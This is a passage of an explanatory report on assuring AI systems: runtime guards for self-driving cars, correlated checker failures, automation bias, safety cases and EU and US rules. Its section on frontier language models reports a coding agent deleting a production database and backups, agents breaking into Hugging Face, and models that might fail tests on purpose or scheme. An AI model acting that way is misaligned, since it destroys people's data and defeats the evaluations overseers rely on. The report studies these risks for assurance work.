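3. It calculates the car's stopping distance. If the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act and then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, this is 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 35 metres.
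4. It adds a margin of five metres. If the remaining distance is less than 40 metres, it overrides the planner and brakes.

If a stationary object is 50 metres ahead, the guard accepts the plan because 48 metres would remain. If the object is 40 metres ahead, only 38 metres would remain, so the guard brakes and the car stops five metres short of it.

Engineers can verify this arithmetic completely, and the check works no matter how bad the plan is. But the check depends on assumptions about the world. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 60 metres to stop and hits the object at about 28 mph. A guard that always assumed a wet road would avoid this crash but would brake unnecessarily early on dry roads.

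Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think engineers can provide strong evidence for such a guard in narrow cases, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Other hazards require different guards. One American study sorted accidents into 37 categories, and the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

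### Guards that need to see

Radar can measure distance without machine learning, but it cannot identify the color of a traffic light or predict whether a pedestrian is about to cross. A guard that needs this information usually needs learned perception too. If the guard uses the same perception output as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian missing from that output.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the classification kept changing, the software never determined her path.

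One answer is to give the guard its own sensors and a simpler task. It could treat everything solid as an obstacle and keep a safe distance, without identifying the obstacle as a bicycle, for example. Another answer is to build separate guards for small, well-defined sets of conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby call micro-ODDs (ODD stands for operational design domain). Radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway guard could detect obstacles further ahead and reduce speed. The car then needs a reliable way to recognise which conditions it is in, but this is much easier than understanding the whole scene.

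A third answer is to use several layers of protection, as nuclear power stations do.

| Layer | Nuclear power station | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Main system | Runs the plant efficiently | Plans the drive using learned perception |
| Safety system | Keeps the plant within safe limits while it runs | Uses separate learned perception to avoid hazards early |
| Emergency system | Shuts the plant down | Brakes, using simple sensors and conventional software |

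The safety system, the middle layer, is useful even if nobody can prove it reliable, because it reduces how often the emergency system has to act. Suppose the main system creates a dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours and the safety system resolves 90% of them. The emergency system then acts once every 10,000 hours. If it fails one time in 1,000, a dangerous situation gets past all three layers once in 10 million hours. However, this result holds only if the emergency system fails that rarely in the situations that the first two layers mishandled, which may be much harder than average.

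Monitors can also give early warning of faults. For instance, a car might record each time it comes within a metre of a pedestrian. Frequent close passes by one car may mean it has a dirty sensor, while a high rate across the fleet suggests a design fault. Engineers call these measures safety performance indicators.

### When two checks fail together

If two independent channels each fail once in 1,000 uses, both will fail together once in a million. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for channels that may not be independent. If their failure probabilities are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the probability that both fail is

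p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The table applies this to two channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses.

| Correlation between failures | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 3,300 |

A correlation of 0.1 makes joint failure about 100 times as likely as with independent channels. One shared weakness, such as low sun that blinds both channels in one use out of 10,000, is enough to produce this correlation.

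Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to establish that two channels fail independently. By the rule of three, showing directly that they fail together less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a joint failure, as many as a single channel would need to meet the same target.

Language models that check one another often make the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the judgements from the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than from the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

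They conclude that choosing accurate checkers matters more than choosing checkers from different families. This is reasonable for models that are often wrong, but at low failure rates almost all joint failures come from the correlation. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would prevent 28% of joint failures, but both would still fail together about once in 3,800 uses.

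A consistency check can detect some errors that two models share, even without knowing the right answers. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, the check detects a shared error. But if both accept only the false claim that 61 is larger, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

Adding more models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

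With three or more channels, the correlations between pairs are not enough to predict how often all of them fail. Suppose each pair among three channels fails together once in 10,000 uses. All three then fail together once in 10,000 uses if every pair fails on the same uses, but never if each pair fails on different ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key or automatic marking could also look like shared failures.

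### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check a network's inputs. A classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object will normally choose one of them even when an image shows something else, as can happen under distribution shift. The simplest detectors of unfamiliar inputs flag an image when the network's top answer has a low confidence score. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from its representations of the training images.

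To compare detectors, researchers often set each one to accept 95% of familiar images and measure what fraction of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepts. This is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR@95. They also report the AUROC, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for one that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on a strong image classifier. The table shows the best result for each measure on six sets of unfamiliar images.

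| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted (FPR@95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| General photographs (OpenImage-O) | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| Places | 25.3% | 0.946 |
| Species | 40.2% | 0.884 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

Fi-ImageNet-1k contains 655 pictures from ImageNet's test data that show none of its 1,000 categories. One picture labelled as an electric ray shows a different kind of fish, a Denison barb. These pictures are unusually difficult because people had mistaken them for familiar categories, so performance on most unfamiliar objects is probably better than 65% suggests.

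The best result on these pictures improved to 51% when the researchers gave a vision-language model a list of similar categories written by another model. When they gave it the correct names of the unfamiliar categories, it wrongly accepted only 6%. The method therefore works well when somebody has anticipated the objects, but a safety monitor is most needed for unexpected ones.

False alarms are a problem even for the best detectors. Suppose a detector catches 98.8% of unfamiliar images but also rejects 5% of familiar ones. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it will raise about 51 false alarms for every real one. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, it would raise an average of three false alarms every two seconds. A car could use such a signal to drive more cautiously, but could not brake hard every time.

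### When stopping is dangerous

A train can halt when it fails, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway can be hit from behind. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) brakes, slowing by 8 metres per second each second. A driver 30 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car will hit the first at a relative speed of 27 mph.

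The guard's false alarms can therefore kill people. If one unnecessary emergency stop in 1,000 caused a fatal crash, a car with a target of 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour could make at most one unnecessary stop every 10,000 hours, even if nothing else caused a fatal crash.

Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this danger and want the middle layer to respond earlier and more gently. In the cardboard box example, that layer could have changed lanes before the emergency system had to brake. But changing lanes safely requires knowing what is beside and behind the car, which again takes perception. Layers can make emergency stops rarer, but developers still have to include the risk from the remaining stops in their estimate of the car's safety.

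### Human supervisors

A system can also hand control to a person, but people need time to understand what is happening. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes five seconds to look up, understand the problem and act travels 150 metres in that time. The safety driver in the Uber car did not brake before the impact.

People may also take the wrong action. In 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland airliner near Kegworth in England. The pilots had learned from earlier versions of the aircraft that smoke in the cabin indicated a fault in the right engine, so they shut that one down, although several instruments correctly showed a fault in the left. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died.

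Doctors reading scans usually have more time, but they may rely too much on the computer's advice, which is known as automation bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. These figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions, and 12 of the 40 main suggestions were deliberately wrong, a far higher error rate than a real system would have.

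Another study that Sánchez reviews did compare readers with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. At these rates, if an AI system missed one cancer in ten, the reader and the AI together would miss 6.1% of all cancers, compared with 2.9% if the AI did not affect the reader. The study had only ten readers, but it shows how a human supervisor's errors can become correlated with those of the system being checked.

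AI support can still improve results overall. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and their workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that AI feedback raised readers' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than about three-quarters of the time. But a safety argument that relies on people to catch the AI's errors depends on their accuracy when the AI is wrong.

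Supervision seems to work better when people can check the output easily. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. They usually caught these errors and often considered them mild. Assessments made with the model's help contained fewer errors overall.

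Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In a trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training reduced the effect. Explanations such as heat maps also helped clinicians only slightly in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

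Supervisors can also reject good advice, so adding one does not always make a system more accurate. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A supervisor who sees one case at a time may not notice that a system performs badly overall. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before the first independent evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Hospitals need to monitor results across many patients as well as have doctors review each alert.

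### Loss of skill

A human backup must also remain able to do the job without the AI. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months after its introduction, their rate in unassisted colonoscopies fell to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference.

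*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant loss of skill in a Norwegian trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted performance, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

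The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill, because its 95% confidence interval for experienced doctors includes detection rates as low as about 23%, which would be a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. A hospital that relies on doctors as a backup could follow Sánchez's suggestion and regularly measure how well they perform without AI.

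## How is the evidence combined into a decision to deploy?

A hospital considering an X-ray classifier has to use test scores, stress tests, heat maps, development records and monitoring plans to decide whether to deploy it. Engineers in nuclear power and offshore oil face the same kind of decision, and they often prepare for it by writing an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case.

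*Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) traces the practice to the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Since then, British offshore operators have had to submit a safety case showing that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to people as far as is reasonably practicable. Operators choose how to do this but have to justify their choice.

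### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a hospital may have evidence that a classifier found 93 of 100 collapsed lungs. To claim that the classifier will find most collapsed lungs next year, the hospital also needs an argument that next year's cases will resemble those 100.

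A defeater is a stated doubt about any part of an assurance case. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses defeaters in a method called Assurance 2.0. Before the case is finished, someone must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on record so that later reviewers can see which doubts were already considered.

The method allows only five kinds of step in an argument.

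| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a claim more precise | "The classifier is safe" becomes "it finds at least 85% of collapsed lungs in adults" |
| Split a claim into parts | One part covers its accuracy now, the other its accuracy after an update |
| Replace a claim with an equivalent one | A claim about next year's patients becomes a claim about last year's |
| Calculate or prove a value | 93 out of 100 gives a lower bound of about 86% |
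| Attach evidence | Radiologists' records support the count of 93 |

Bloomfield and Rushby generally expect the smaller claims to guarantee the larger one. They also ask whether the evidence would support the opposite claim equally well, which is the same idea as Kaur's likelihood ratio. A finished case should state how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that judgement, where 95% confidence means they should expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

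### An X-ray classifier in a second hospital

In an invented example, a classifier looks for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, although a radiologist still reads every image. Its developers tested it at hospital A. Hospital B wants to install it and requires it to find at least 85% of collapsed lungs in adults over the next year.

| Evidence | Claim | Result | Main doubt |
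|---|---|---|---|
| Test | It finds at least 85% of collapsed lungs at hospital A | 282 of 300 found | Hospital B may be different |
| Shift | It also does so at hospital B | 93 of 100 found | These cases may be unusually easy |
| Interpretability | It responds to the collapsed lung | Heat maps usually mark the correct side of the chest | Something else on that side may cause the response |
| Process | No development error inflated the scores | No patient is in both the training and test sets, and the installed file matches the tested one | The labels may share a mistake |
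| Monitoring | Staff will notice if it gets worse | A monthly comparison with radiologists' reports | The classifier may influence those reports |

The local result has a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%, so the classifier seems to meet the requirement. But doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. A reviewer therefore adds the defeater that the classifier may be recognising drains.

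Suppose staff find that 60 of the 100 local patients already had a drain. The classifier found all 60 but only 33 of the other 40, or about 83%, with an interval of 68% to 91%. Doctors have already diagnosed the patients with a drain, so the hospital wants the classifier for those without one, and the evidence no longer supports the 85% claim for them.

This is the weakest point in the case, but there are others. If hospital B sees five untreated collapsed lungs a month, a fall in detection from 90% to 75% would add less than one missed case a month, so staff could take a long time to notice. The table also has no claim about false alarms. If the classifier flagged a third of all X-rays, moving them to the front of the queue would do little good.

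If the true detection rate for untreated patients is 90%, hospital B needs about 200 such cases to show that the rate is above 85%. It could search its archive for each patient's first X-ray, taken before treatment. But at five cases a month, it would have to go back more than three years, and its equipment may have changed since then.

Meanwhile, the hospital could run the classifier without letting it change the queue. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. Because this trial affects no patient's care, a bad decision to run it would do little harm and be easy to recover from, so the trial needs much less evidence than full deployment.

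### Why the evidence does not simply add up

The chest drains weaken the evidence in nearly every row of the table. Hospital A's test may have included them too. The heat maps could mark the correct side of the chest because the drain is there, and the monthly comparison would count easy cases along with hard ones. The development records would show nothing wrong, because a treated collapsed lung is still correctly labelled as a collapsed lung. Only the two process results are unaffected, because drains don't affect whether the training and test sets share patients or whether the installed file matches the tested one.

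Suppose the two tests and the heat maps each have a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that the classifier works. If these errors were independent, the chance that all three are wrong would be 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the classifier relies on drains, and this would make all three wrong, that chance is at least 5%. More evidence of the same kinds would barely reduce it.

The calculation is different when a case needs several claims to all be true. If there are five such claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 77% if they are independent. The chance rises to 95% if the same problem would make all of them false, and falls to 75% if no two can be false together. A cautious reviewer who doesn't know how the doubts are related should use 75%. Shared assumptions are therefore most dangerous when people treat several results as separate confirmations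 of one claim.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, gives similar examples from physical systems. Backup components may share software, calibration or a power supply, and parts that passed verification separately may fail when combined because their assumptions conflict.

The British nuclear industry tries to limit double counting. Under a rule Stroud describes, justifying complex technology such as software requires evidence of good production and separate evidence from independent checks. The same technique cannot count towards both. This helps, but two techniques can still depend on the same mistaken assumption. In the X-ray example, the hospital's records and its local test would count as separate evidence, yet neither would reveal that most of the patients had already received treatment.

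### Updating confidence during use

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to attach numbers to a safety case and change them as new evidence arrives. They represent confidence in a claim by belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. If r observations support the claim and s count against it, then

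b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The 2 is an adjustable weight that controls how quickly uncertainty falls. Nine successes and one failure give a belief of 75%, a disbelief of 8% and an uncertainty of 17%. With 900 successes and 100 failures, the success rate is the same, but uncertainty falls to 0.2%.

Their example is a network that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%, a disbelief of 4.3% and an uncertainty of 0.1%. The researchers then raised the uncertainty by hand, because these counts do not reflect doubts about the quality of the test data.

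They linked this claim to a safety performance indicator, with a threshold that shows whether the claim still holds:

1. For each camera frame in a driving simulator, a program compares the detected cones with the real ones.
2. A frame counts as a violation if the network missed at least half of the cones within a set distance.
3. After ten frames, the program turns the number of good frames and violations into belief, disbelief and uncertainty about the indicator.
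4. It adds this evidence to the evidence for the original claim.
5. If there were violations, it also moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief.

The last step deliberately applies a penalty that is not part of ordinary probability theory. Suppose belief in the claim is 88%, disbelief is 10% and uncertainty is 2%, and three of the next ten frames are violations. Adding this evidence lowers belief to 86%. Disbelief in the indicator is 3/12, or 25%, so if the penalty moves a quarter of the belief to disbelief, belief falls to 65%. Under this version of the rule, belief would return to 88% after 22 groups of ten frames without a violation.

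In the simulations, belief fell when the network missed cones, and belief was slow to recover. A short night-time drive left more uncertainty because it produced little evidence. Herd and Heinemann suggest that fleet managers could restrict the cars or add human oversight when disbelief passes a limit.

The method looks more useful for raising an alarm than for estimating risk. It assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, an assumption the researchers hope to relax in later work. At 30 frames a second, 220 good frames take about seven seconds and may all show the same easy scene. The published procedure also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so confidence in the cone detector could rise on an empty road. Outside a simulator, the car could not identify the cones it had missed. Conservative Bayesian inference is harder to apply to a stream of camera frames, but it is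 at least designed to give a worst-case forecast.

### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and policing as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Four of its articles cover most of the evidence in the X-ray case.

| Article | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 10, data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible |
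| 13, transparency | Give users instructions on the system's accuracy, limits and known risks |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it |
| 15, robustness | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists poisoned data and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must guard against. The law requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no number, so a developer can follow the article's wording and still disagree with a regulator about whether a network is robust enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

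None of these four duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption accounts poorly for distribution shift, because moving a classifier to a hospital with different patients can invalidate its test results even if its design stays the same.

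Medical devices must already meet EU rules separate from the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that a reform the Commission proposed in December 2025 would make those rules the main framework for AI devices too. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection companies with a commercial interest in independent checks, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients.

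In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans for updating devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the intended changes and the tests that each new version must pass. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

The AI Act affects aircraft indirectly, by requiring the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that they have managed the data and training carefully enough to find and correct errors.

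Carmakers can use two voluntary standards. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, from requirements and data to the assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. According to Herd and Heinemann, an argument is valid under UL 4600 only if evidence supports every claim and factual, objective data support the evidence. UL 4600 was also the first standard to introduce safety performance indicators for autonomous vehicles.

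A safety case can follow a recognised structure and still cover very little. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built one for SimLingo, a driving model that takes instructions in ordinary language. They considered nine situations, such as overtaking and reversing, and argued that the model accepts safe instructions and rejects dangerous ones. Their main claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use in a driving simulator. Using it in a real car would require a new argument.

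### Safety cases for frontier language models

A conventional safety case starts from a known system in a known environment, but a frontier language model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, may end up in thousands of different products. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers work through some representative applications in detail. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a supplier may update a model without the consent of the company whose safety case depends on it.

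One response is an inability argument: a model cannot cause a certain harm because it lacks the necessary skills, as shown by its failure on difficult tests of those skills. Lee and colleagues cite a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. Stroud describes an inability argument from Google DeepMind about scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Outsiders have since reviewed that argument.

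An advantage of inability arguments is that they don't require knowing what a model would choose to do. But a model that can tell it is being tested might fail on purpose. This is a particular problem for a safety case about scheming, which has to show that the model can't hide its abilities.

The arguments also stop working as models improve. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could credibly argue that the strongest models are incapable of cyberattacks. Their developers have to argue instead that safeguards would prevent serious harm or that the model would not attempt it, and both are harder to show than a lack of skill.

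Evidence about a model can also support a weaker claim than it seems to. Stroud recounts an April 2026 report by the founder of PocketOS, a software company, that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database and backups. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. It would have scored perfectly on a test of whether it could state the rules, but that score would have supported only the claim that it knew them. A safety case would have needed evidence that the agent followed the rules or lacked permission to delete the data.

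Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and national safety frameworks they examined did not mention guards or other layers of protection around the model. The frameworks relied on weak tests such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and on further training to fix any problems. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Their criticism is strongest for dangerous actions that a separate program can block, such as deleting a database.

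### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Confirmation bias is a danger because the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to deal with the hazard. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that engineers should look for ways a system could be unsafe instead of trying to show that it is safe.

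Bloomfield and Rushby agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main hazards in assurance. Their remedies include defeaters, independent reviewers and counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. A team can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it. These remedies work well for doubts that somebody raises, but in the X-ray example they would work only if a reviewer thought of chest drains. Assurance 2.0 also requires that reviewers be unable to think of any new information that would change their judgement. It is hard to see how a reviewer could honestly claim this about a large neural network by itself, which is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby want guards around it.

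Another criticism is that safety cases can become paperwork. Stroud shows the certificate of a car that passed its annual British roadworthiness test with a nail in one tyre. The owner would still want to deal with the nail. Similarly, a developer could complete every section of a safety case without learning whether the system is safe. Safety performance indicators partly address this by giving each claim a measurement that can show it to be false. They work only if the developer chooses revealing measurements and has to act on the results.

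The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is also thin. Britain reorganised its offshore regulation when it introduced them, so a fall in accidents would not show which change was responsible. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents that did occur to mistakes in the requirements, and ultimately to problems such as overlooked hazards. But aviation achieved this record largely through detailed standards, so it is weak evidence for safety cases in particular.

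Defenders of safety cases can reply that a hospital has to decide whether to install a classifier anyway, and that outsiders can challenge the hospital's reasons more easily if it writes them down. This is a good argument for writing a safety case, but not for treating its existence as evidence that the system is safe. Researchers could test the benefit by hiding a flaw such as the chest drains in the evidence, giving that evidence to two groups of reviewers, one with a structured argument and one without, and comparing how many in each group find the flaw.
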